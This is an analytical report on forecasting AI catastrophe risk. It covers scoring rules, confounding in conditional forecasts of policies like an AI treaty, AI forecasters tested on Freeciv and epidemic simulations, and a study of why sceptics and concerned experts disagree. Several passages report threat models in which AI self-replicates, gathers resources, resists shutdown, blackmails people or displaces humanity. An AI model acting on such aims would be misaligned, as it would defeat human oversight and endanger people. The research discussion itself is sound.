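With 200 questions, the lower forecast of 0.4% implies 0.8 events on average, and the higher forecast of 3% implies six. Suppose a judge chose the higher forecast if three or more events happened and the lower one otherwise. The judge would be wrong about 5% of the time if the lower forecast were right and about 6% of the time if the higher one were. But there aren't 200 independent threats to humanity's survival. Splitting the century into years doesn't create more evidence, because 78 single years without the event are the same observation as one 78-year period without it.

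We can learn little about the risk of nuclear war from a period without one. If the true risk had been 5% a year from 1997 to 2022, the world would still have had a 28% chance of avoiding it. Tetlock and colleagues consider it their study's deepest shortcoming that they can't get enough feedback from a single run of history. Their scale made small risks even harder to study because it moved in steps of ten percentage points. People who thought a risk was 3% had to answer zero, and 65% of all answers were zero.

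They recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes, which penalizes a forecaster by −ln(*p*) if an event happens, where *p* is the probability they gave it. After an extinction-level event, the two forecasters would receive penalties of 5.5 and 3.5, a much wider gap than between their Brier scores of 0.99 and 0.94. This gives people a better reason not to dismiss a small risk. If no such event happens, though, the two forecasters' logarithmic scores differ by less than 0.03, because changing the scoring rule doesn't add evidence.

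Larger probabilities are far easier to test. About 20 independent questions can distinguish a 10% chance from a 40% chance about as reliably as 200 can distinguish 0.4% from 3%. Organisers could therefore score people on smaller AI accidents and attacks, which happen more often. A funder would still have to assume that people who judge those well also judge extinction well. Organisers could also score people on simulated wars or markets, which researchers can run thousands of times to find the true probabilities, though only for the simulated world.

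### What the 2030 results could add

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. The institute can then check whether the participants who were most accurate by 2025 are still ahead. This would directly test whether skill carries over, though only from three years to eight. The questions cover AI, computer research spending, employment, climate technology, disease outbreaks and nuclear weapons.

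One forecasting question is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one if he says so, but the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one if he doesn't. Such a statement from Bostrom would be strong evidence about which group better understood the speed of AI progress, but not about which is right about the risk of AI killing everyone. Eight years without an extinction would also give a funder almost no evidence about that risk, since even a 3% risk by 2100, spread evenly, is only about 0.3% by 2030.

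Several of the 2030 questions repeat ones that have already resolved, such as the cost of green hydrogen. Someone who correctly expected expensive hydrogen in 2024 has an advantage on the 2030 question, just as anyone who was right about Pakistan in 1998 scored well at every forecast range. The institute would get a fairer test by ranking people on one subject and checking them on another, or by scoring only changes that happen after 2025.

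## Whether a conditional forecast measures what an intervention would cause

Even a forecaster who stayed accurate for decades could mislead a funder about a policy's effect. Suppose the funder asks for the chance of a catastrophe if the major powers sign an AI treaty. Governments rarely sign such treaties unless something has frightened them, so a signing would suggest that AI had turned out to be dangerous. A good forecaster allows for this and gives a high probability. But the funder wants to know how signing the treaty would change the chance of a catastrophe, and the forecast partly reflects the danger that prompted governments to sign.

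### How a treaty that halves the risk can look harmful

Suppose AI is dangerous in 30% of possible worlds. Governments sign a treaty in 80% of the dangerous worlds and in 10% of the others. The treaty halves the chance of a catastrophe, from 20% to 10% in dangerous worlds and from 2% to 1% in the others. The table shows the results for 1,000 possible worlds.

| | Treaty signed | No treaty |
|---|---|---|
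| Dangerous worlds | 240 | 60 |
| Other worlds | 70 | 630 |
| Expected catastrophes | 24.7 | 24.6 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 8.0% | 3.6% |

The treaty would halve the risk, from 7.4% if governments signed it in none of the 1,000 worlds to 3.7% if they signed it in all of them. But a panel with perfect judgment would forecast an 8.0% risk with a treaty and 3.6% without one, because 77% of the worlds that have a treaty are dangerous, compared with 9% of the worlds that don't. A funder who subtracted one forecast from the other would wrongly conclude that the treaty adds 4.4 percentage points of risk.

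A conditional forecast can differ from the effect of an intervention when a confounder influences both the decision and the outcome. Statisticians write P(catastrophe | treaty) for the risk in worlds where governments happen to sign a treaty, and P(catastrophe | do(treaty)) for the risk if someone made them sign everywhere. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* applies the old warning that correlation does not imply causation to markets in which people bet on what will happen if a decision goes one way or the other. Even when these markets work well, they yield the first kind of probability. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which the confounder is whether Kim Jong-un still rules North Korea, which affects both who wins a US election and whether the US suffers a nuclear attack.

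The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose half of all worlds have cautious governments and a 4% risk, and the other half have reckless governments and an 8% risk. Cautious governments pass an audit law 60% of the time and reckless ones 20%. The law has no effect on the risk. Correct conditional forecasts would still give a 5% risk with the law and 6.7% without it.

In the treaty example, even the true effect of 3.7 points may be the wrong number for a funder. It is an average over all 1,000 worlds, including the 310 in which governments would sign anyway. A campaign can only matter in the other 690. Most of those are fairly safe, and a treaty there would cut the risk from 3.6% to 1.8%. The campaign would be worth more if it mostly persuaded frightened governments that were close to signing. A panel therefore has to consider in which worlds a campaign would succeed,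 as well as how often.

### Conditioning on what came before

An organiser who knows about the confounder can ask about each kind of world separately, then combine the answers:

effect = sum over kinds of world of P(kind) × [P(catastrophe | treaty, kind) − P(catastrophe | no treaty, kind)]

In the example, this gives 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × (−1), or −3.7 points, which is correct. P(kind) has to be the chance of each kind of world before anyone decides about a treaty.

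The number of forecasts grows quickly with the number of facts considered, as it does in a Bayesian network. With ten yes-or-no facts about the world, the panel would have to make 2,048 forecasts. Alexander points out that this would be crazy to ask of people but might only slightly raise the cost of an AI forecast. At least one company already tries something like it, though no studies show how well it works. A commenter on *Prediction Markets are Confounded* argues that the number of forecasts stays manageable if each fact depends directly on only a few others.

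A harder problem is that nobody can observe how dangerous the world is. Panellists could instead condition on a warning sign, such as a serious AI accident before 2030. Suppose the sign appears in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of the others. After the adjustment, the treaty still seems to raise the risk, by 2.6 points rather than the unadjusted 4.4. Even if the sign appeared in 95% of dangerous worlds and 5% of the others, the adjusted forecasts would show a reduction of just 1.0 point, when the true reduction is 3.7. Adjusting for a rough measure of a strong confounder can leave most of the error.

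Organisers can also condition on too much. If a treaty works by slowing AI down, and the panel compares worlds with the same speed of AI progress, the comparison leaves out most of the treaty's benefit. The conditions should cover only what comes before the decision.

Another approach is to give forecasters all the information the decision-makers have. They then learn nothing new about the world from the decision, so conditional forecasts come close to measuring its effect. This works best just before a decision. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes something similar for other reasons. AI systems with read-only access to every leading company's code and research notes would forecast disasters, and a high enough forecast would trigger a pause in development.

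One of Abaluck's sample questions asks for the risk of an AI-assisted biological disaster if OpenAI releases GPT-7 by June 2028 without extra safeguards. A company is more likely to skip the safeguards if its tests have found the model harmless, which could make the forecast reassuringly low. Access to the company's notes would help forecasters account for tests already run, but not for future ones. Abaluck concedes that forecasts of each regulation's effects matter more for decisions, and that conditional forecasts can show a need for action without showing which action is right.

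### Leaving the decision to chance

Random choice removes confounding altogether. Suppose a foundation announces that it will decide one in every 100 grants by coin toss, and asks forecasters to bet on what will happen if the coin comes up heads or tails. The result of the toss is unrelated to the state of the world, so the two forecasts should differ only by the effect of the grant. In the treaty example, they would be 3.7% and 7.4%. The foundation would cancel the bets on the other 99 decisions, so it would need to offer stakes about 100 times as large to give forecasters the same reason to think hard.

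Governments will not decide on a treaty at random, but they could randomize some smaller decisions. A regulator with enough inspectors to audit only half of the AI companies at a time could choose by lottery which half to audit first, and forecasters could predict the number of serious incidents in each half. The difference between the two forecasts would estimate how audits affect incidents at the audited companies. It would reveal little about how audits affect the risk of a global catastrophe, because a disaster that starts at one company can harm everyone, and because companies still waiting for an audit may tighten their procedures in advance.

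### Asking for the effect directly

The simplest remedy is to tell panellists to count only what the policy itself would cause, as the nuclear study did. Panellists then estimate the right quantity, but nobody can score their answers, because we can observe what happens with the policy or without it, but not both. Organisers could pay panellists for predicting one another's answers, but if most panellists confuse the policy's effect with a conditional forecast, they will be paid for making the same mistake.

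Organisers can at least check which question a panellist answered. Conditional forecasts have to average out to the overall forecast:

P(catastrophe) = P(treaty) × P(catastrophe | treaty) + P(no treaty) × P(catastrophe | no treaty)

In the treaty example, the conditional forecasts of 8.0% and 3.6%, weighted by the 31% chance of a treaty, average to about 5%, which matches the overall risk. The estimates of what a treaty would cause, 3.7% and 7.4%, average to about 6.3% with the same weights. A panellist who sees confounding but whose answers average exactly to the overall risk has probably given conditional forecasts, whatever the instructions asked for. Because people round their answers, this check will only catch large differences, and it can't show whether anyone's estimate of the effect is right.

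### Rerunning a game of Civilization

To test those estimates, researchers need a setting they can rerun with one thing changed, such as a simulation. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency behind the ACE tournament, began a programme to do this in 2017. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, hardly anyone had measured how accurately people judge what would have happened under different circumstances, although lessons learned from intelligence failures are usually based on such judgments. The programme's model question was how history would have differed if someone had acted differently on a certain date. IARPA had hundreds of people answer questions like this about complex simulations.

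One of the simulations was the strategy game Civilization V, which Philip Tetlock described in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in June 2019, *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*. Computer players ran the civilisations. Forecasters read a "world report" on how one game had unfolded, then judged how it would have gone if something had been different at, say, turn 100. The organisers could rerun the game to find out. IARPA banned machine learning and didn't let the research teams rerun the game themselves, because intelligence analysts can't rerun history.

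Tetlock had expected people who were good at the game to be good at these questions. Some of them were not very accurate, while some people who knew little about the game but used simple statistical rules did reasonably well. He still thought the best teams would combine the two kinds of knowledge. These were impressions from research in progress, and IARPA's summary of the finished programme gives no accuracy scores, so they are weak evidence for preferring either kind of person. But if they hold up, they count against choosing panellists for a record of running AI policy well, because someone can be good at choosing policies without being able to judge what the alternatives would have caused.

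### ForecastBench-Sim

The Forecasting Research Institute has since applied the idea to AI forecasters. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. They stopped each game at turn 60, gave the AI systems a report on it, and asked about later turns. To test forecasts of interventions, they copied the saved game, changed one thing and played on. They either switched one civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury.

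Lee and colleagues had each of nine AI models forecast the outcome with and without being told of the change, then compared both forecasts with what happened in the altered game. Being told of the change improved every model's average score, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The gains show that the models could predict something about the effects, but even a slight move in the right direction could improve a forecast's score.

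A separate check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the prompt included an "if" clause that changed nothing. With the real switch to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360, compared with the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The conditional wording evidently wasn't the problem, but the model's forecasts for the altered game were badly wrong. Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations because they were small and ran each altered game only once. They also asked ten people ordinary questions about the game, and the group's combined forecasts did no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

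*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a larger version, followed in November. It tested 24 AI models and replayed each situation 1,000 times to compare forecasts with true probabilities instead of single outcomes. In Freeciv, it tested conditional forecasts that involved no intervention. A model made a forecast, learned one true fact about turns 61 to 90 (for example, that a civilisation had lost three cities), and forecast again. The correct answer was how often the forecast event happened in the replays where that fact was true.

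| Method of forecasting after the fact is known | Average squared error | Typical gap from the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI model | 0.119 | about 34 points |
| How often similar events happened in other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | about 25 points |
| The true probability before the fact, ignoring the fact | 0.015 | about 12 points |

No model beat the simple rule of using frequencies from other games. Giving the models the fact didn't improve their forecasts on average, and only seven of the 24 models improved. But when the fact changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. They got the size of the adjustment wrong. A funder could use a forecaster like that to spot a harmful policy but not to rank several helpful ones.

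To test forecasts about interventions, Lee and colleagues used four simulated epidemics in a population of 5,000. The models were given a report on the first 20 days and then forecast how many new infections there would be if a vaccination campaign on day 21 reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. In one epidemic, the true median number of new infections by day 40 was 2,845 without a vaccine, 1,813 at 25% coverage and 161 at 90%.

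The models did much better here than in Freeciv. All 23 that answered every question beat a rule that ignored the vaccine, and 22 beat their own no-vaccine forecasts. But their relative errors grew as the intervention got stronger. By day 40, the average error was about 14% of new infections without a vaccine and about 52% at 90% coverage. On the no-vaccine questions, only seven of the 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the numbers in the report. This favours explicit risk models, at least where someone knows the right equations.

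These scores measure how well a model predicted the outcome under vaccination, not how well it predicted the vaccine's effect. Suppose two forecasters both expect 2,545 infections without a vaccine in the epidemic above, which is 300 too few. At 25% coverage, one forecasts 1,513 and the other 2,113. Both are again off by 300, one too low and the other too high, so they get the same score for that forecast. But the first expects the vaccine to prevent 1,032 infections, which is correct, and the second expects it to prevent 432. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not isolate skill at estimating effects. They could calculate that skill from their replays, and the result would be more useful for policy.

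Neither version of the benchmark tests for the confusion in the treaty example either. To do that, the experimenters would have to ask about the same event in two forms, such as a civilisation that becomes a republic during play and one that they turn into a republic themselves. If struggling civilisations are more likely to change government, a forecaster who understood the difference would give different answers to the two questions.

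### How AI forecasters handle conditional questions

Alexander discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's test of conditional questions with people at the institute. He said the AI systems that did badly on it about a year ago seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The specialists he talked to expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, although it has roughly caught up on ordinary ones. They would not guess how AI compared with an average smart person on conditional questions. The institute is working on a new comparison, which Alexander expected within a few months of November 2026.

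Alexander lists FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic among the companies that sell conditional forecasts, so a funder can already buy an AI estimate of a treaty's effect, though no one has shown that such estimates are accurate. A model's high rank on ordinary forecasting questions is only weak evidence that it can estimate such effects. Accuracy about the simulated vaccinations had a correlation of 0.45 with accuracy on ForecastBench's real-world questions among 17 models scored on both, but the 95% interval ran from −0.14 to 0.88.

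### Predicting the results of real experiments

Researchers can also test forecasts of effects on real people by asking experts to predict the results of randomized experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics how 15 kinds of incentive would change the effort that about 10,000 participants put into a dull typing task. The academics' average forecast was fairly accurate and beat 96% of the individual academics. The academics predicted the level of effort better than students and online workers did, but were no better at ranking the incentives. More senior and more highly cited academics were no more accurate than the others.

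Ranking treatments was even harder in "megastudies", which test dozens of treatments on one population at once. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise among about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. About 45% significantly increased gym visits, but outside judges could not predict which would work best. A later megastudy tested 22 text reminders about flu vaccination on pharmacy customers, and neither experts nor laypeople identified the most effective one.

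These comparisons were probably harder than the ones a funder of AI safety makes. Two text messages may differ by only a few words and have almost the same true effect, whereas a treaty and a research grant work in very different ways. But the safety measures that experts rated highest in the surveys described earlier also had similar ratings. The megastudies are a good reason not to trust the order within such a group, even when a panel agrees on it.

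Only 8% of the gym programmes still had a detectable effect after the four weeks ended, so even a perfect forecast of the immediate effects would have been a poor guide to lasting ones. The comparison on development programmes mentioned earlier covered effects over several years, but it scored forecasters on the ranges they gave, and someone can give good ranges for each programme and still rank the programmes wrongly.

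### From games and gyms to AI policy

Tetlock thought that Civilization resembled the real world in having tangled causes, irreversible choices, and a good deal of chance. He said "the really big question" was whether skill at the game carries over. The differences between the two matter a great deal for AI policy. Freeciv has fixed rules, which AI models may have read about in training, and its computer players don't invent ways around a new law. An AI company facing an audit requirement might move its riskiest work abroad or train its models to pass the audit. A forecaster could do very well in every test described here without having to anticipate such responses.

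The tests are therefore better at ruling methods out than at approving them. If AI models misjudge how much to change a forecast after learning that a civilisation in the game has lost three cities, a funder shouldn't rely on their estimate of how much a treaty would lower the risk in 2080. Accurate forecasts in the game would justify only a little more confidence in that estimate.

Confounding will also affect some interventions much more than others. Governments are most likely to adopt treaties and emergency pauses when AI looks dangerous, so conditional forecasts will tend to make these policies look worse than they are. A foundation's decision next month on whether to fund safety research reveals almost nothing about how dangerous AI will be, so a conditional forecast about that grant should come close to its true effect. A panel asked about both kinds of intervention could rank research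 above a treaty for this reason alone. To compare them on equal terms, the organiser could ask about a grant to the treaty campaign that is also decided next month, though the effects might then be too small to show in panellists' rounded answers.

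## Why experts and superforecasters disagree

Confounding can distort a ranking even when panellists agree about how dangerous AI is, and they often disagree. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, and months of debate hardly changed either group's views. How a funder should respond depends on the kind of disagreement. If the groups expect different things to happen by 2030, the funder can wait and see who was right. If they mean different things by "catastrophe", an organiser can rewrite the question. But if they disagree about how a very capable AI would behave, or about what makes an argument convincing, neither waiting nor rewriting the question will help much.

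*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI risk debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, uses a similar scheme, sorting the speakers' differences by whether they involve definitional, factual, causal or moral premises. The Forecasting Research Institute studied disagreement more directly, by having people who disagreed argue with one another.

### Two months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023 with 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts "concerned" about AI. Both groups forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

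The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued in an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics could also question AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

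Even that small movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the policy response to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to react. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock either, because each side could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms the other side used. This kind of deadlock isn't unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried the method, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

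The gap between 20% and 0.12% is between two groups chosen more for their opinions on AI risk than for their professions, so it does not show how far experts and superforecasters usually differ. The organisers picked sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and concerned participants whom they expected to put it above 10%. They found the concerned participants partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Two of the sceptics were domain experts, and several of the concerned participants had strong forecasting records.

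### Evidence due by 2030

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers would change people's minds, and made forecasts on the most promising. The crux that best brought the two sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

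The table shows the forecasts of two participants, under the aliases the study gave them. Among all possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, they were the median pair for how much this question would reduce their disagreement.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
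| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would widen the gap between Blake's and Yael's estimates, and a "no" would narrow it. Combining their odds gives a 22% chance of "yes", so the gap should average about 21.7 points once the answer is known, one point less than now. On Rosenberg and colleagues' logarithmic measure, answering the question would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

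This reduction is small for one of the best questions anyone found because each person's conditional forecasts have to average out to their overall forecast. By her own odds, Yael should therefore expect no change on average. The expected narrowing comes entirely from Blake's belief that "yes" is less likely than Yael thinks. A single question can close a large gap only if the two sides expect different answers and the answer would greatly change at least one side's forecast.

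Whether AI solves novel mathematical problems by 2030 would matter even less. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group gave it 10%. If it happened, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant would put it at 20% instead of about 24%. If the mathematical results of 2026 meet that question's terms, they should have done little to settle the disagreement about catastrophe.

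Some evidence would widen the gap. One question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their own estimates of the risk. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put it at one in a billion, wouldn't change her estimate either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, so on average Riley and Claire would end up about three percentage points further apart.

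### How to value a question

The institute also scores questions by their value of information, which is how much one person expects the answer to change their forecast. Let *p* be the person's estimate of the risk now and *q* their estimate once they know the answer. The size of the change is:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* × ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

The value of the question is the average change, weighted by how likely each answer is:

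value = P(yes) × D(risk if yes, *p*) + P(no) × D(risk if no, *p*)

Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and is considering two possible warning signs, one common and one rare. The figures for the common sign come from an example by Rosenberg and colleagues, and those for the rare sign are made up for comparison.

| | Common sign | Rare sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it appears by 2030 | 35% | 1% |
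| Risk if it appears | 28% | 60% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 15.7% | 19.6% |
| Value of information | 0.0104 | 0.0039 |
| Share of the maximum | 2.1% | 0.8% |

For the common sign, the sum is 0.35 × 0.0183 + 0.65 × 0.0061. The maximum, about 0.50 here, is what the person would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The rare sign would triple the estimated risk, yet it is worth less than half as much as the common one because it will probably never appear. A question is worth nothing if neither answer would change the forecast. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* files, a sceptic, Eve, gave serious AI-assisted cyberattacks a 15% chance and would have kept her risk estimate at 3% whether or not they happened.

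By this measure, each group's most valuable question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, this was whether the 2022 tournament's median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and for the concerned group it was the question about alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, which they think is a more likely explanation than tribal loyalty.

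In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find valuable questions. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate substantially. They could then suppose that the event had happened and name another, producing a branching diagram of possible futures. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much the answer to each would change their minds. The table shows the five that scored highest in a comparison with popular questions from two forecasting platforms.

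| Question | Average share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, travel, housing or the internet? | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning bring in? | 1.68% |
| Do developers have to disable an expensive AI system that seeks power? | 1.59% |
| Do pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible? | 1.37% |
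| Best of the popular platform questions | 0.28% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones from the platforms (p = 0.025). The comparison is a little unfair because platform users aren't trying to learn about extinction. Even the best question would give these superforecasters only about 6% of what they would gain from knowing the outcome itself.

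Experts tended to value questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI, while superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms. But both groups valued the questions about people losing access to services and about power-seeking AI. These developments are probably better to watch for than most AI benchmarks, though the evidence comes from very few people.

### Similar fears on different timetables

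The two sides in the adversarial collaboration were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The question covered extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The table gives median forecasts.

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
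| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.) The concerned group's final forecast of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Counting less extreme outcomes cuts the ratio to about five, and extending the period to 3023 cuts it to 1.3. Much of the apparent difference therefore depends on a definition that few disasters would meet. In percentage points, however, the broader definition widened the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period narrowed it.

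Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that still needed people. They also saw a 20% chance that such powerful AI would be developed but not widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that AI would speed up its own development and could act through computers and through people it paid or blackmailed.

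They also disagreed about which goals an advanced AI would pursue. The concerned group thought that almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, an idea known as instrumental convergence, and that people would be in the way. Sceptics accepted that this could happen, but pointed out that there are countless possible goals and saw no good reason to think the dangerous ones especially likely.

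People can have these disagreements about causes and still make identical short-range forecasts. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. They disagree on one crucial point, which is how much AI's test scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Lifland's median date for such AI was around 2031 when he discussed this, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away. Another year of test scores might not narrow their disagreement.

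### Which side has to explain itself

The sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, while the concerned group argued that survival would require many things to go right. These arguments can lead to very different estimates, even when neither relies on an obviously unreasonable assumption. For example, if extinction takes four independent failures, each with a 20% chance, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If survival takes four independent successes, each with a 93% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.93⁴, or 25%. The participants didn't supply these figures, but the results are close to the two groups' starting medians.

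Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Sceptics began with the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants began with the view that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to extinctions, as when humans reached most continents and large mammals died out.

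Some readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary questioned this account. One pointed out that nobody knows whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only this one, and that trusting only this one could be special pleading. Another thought that anyone predicting things that have never happened, such as human-level AI or a technology able to kill everyone, has to offer a theory, whatever their temperament. A third replied that if an argument doesn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough.

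That reply would be stronger if forecasters with better track records gave lower estimates of the risk. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about 2100, so the sceptics' resistance is some evidence against the argument but not decisive. Researchers could test part of the dispute by checking whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast worse on other subjects, which the institute lists as a question for future work.

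### Disagreement within each group

When a study doesn't select participants for their disagreement, forecasts differ little by profession. In the 2025 LEAP panel, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, few of them statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, though they expected slightly less progress. Individual experts differed widely, and disagreement between them accounted for about half of the variation. A quarter of them thought AI-discovered drugs would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

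People may disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it will do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and to say how likely each scenario was.

Suppose two economists both expect growth of 8% a year if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't, but one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%. Their overall forecasts are 4.4% and 2.6%, and they differ only because the economists disagree about how likely rapid progress is. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 25% chance and still expect 2% growth without it, but one expects it to bring 8% growth and the other 4%. Their overall forecasts are then 3.5% and 2.5%, and the disagreement is about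 how much rapid progress would raise growth.

Real experts were much more like the second pair. For economic growth in 2050, less than 5% of the variation came from differences between the scenarios. The rest concerned how much growth a given pace of AI progress would bring, with 69% of the variation coming from individuals' uncertainty and 26% from disagreement between people. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, well short of the explosive growth that some theorists predict.

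However, the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. If two people agree about 2030 but expect different progress over the next 20 years, the calculation counts this as a disagreement about the economy. That problem doesn't arise for growth in 2030, and the scenarios still accounted for only about 5% of the disagreement there, but new abilities would have had little time to affect the economy by then. The result also concerns only growth, and disagreement about catastrophe might divide differently. It is consistent with the adversarial collaboration, in which both sides expected powerful AI this century and argued about its consequences.

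### Changes by spring 2026

The two groups' views have since moved closer together. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about how important AI will be by 2040, and the gap between superforecasters' and experts' average ratings had roughly halved, from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards, as the most likely outcome. By spring 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century", the level of electricity. Most participants' answers changed little, with 74% staying within one level of their earlier answer.

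The two groups also gave similar dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

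Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts about AI's effects. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. 51% of superforecasters thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 68% of experts.

None of this shows that the gap between extinction forecasts has closed. In 2023, the sceptics and the concerned group also agreed that powerful AI was coming this century, but their forecasts of existential catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 100.

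### When the disagreement changes a ranking

In the nuclear study, experts and superforecasters ranked six policies almost identically, even though their estimates of the risk differed fivefold. That can happen when two groups agree about what causes a risk and disagree only about how large it is. In the adversarial collaboration, they disagreed about the causes as well.

| How AI causes extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
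|---|---|---|
| AI does it on purpose | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI does it by accident | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to do it | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Suppose two grants cost the same, and one would halve the risk that AI kills everyone on purpose while the other would halve the risk from human misuse. By the concerned group's medians, the first grant would reduce risk by 6 percentage points and the second by 0.25. By the sceptics' medians, the reductions would be 0.010 and 0.015 points. The concerned group should fund the first grant and the sceptics the second, so averaging their estimates of the total risk would not settle which to fund.

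The two groups' conditional forecasts show a similar pattern. The next table gives each group's median risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, first if an event happens by 2030 and then if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if it happens, if not | Sceptics: if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2%, 24% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| International agreements pause AI development for six months | 9%, 22% | 0.09%, 0.10% |
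| AI regulation | 18%, 28% | 0.10%, 0.14% |
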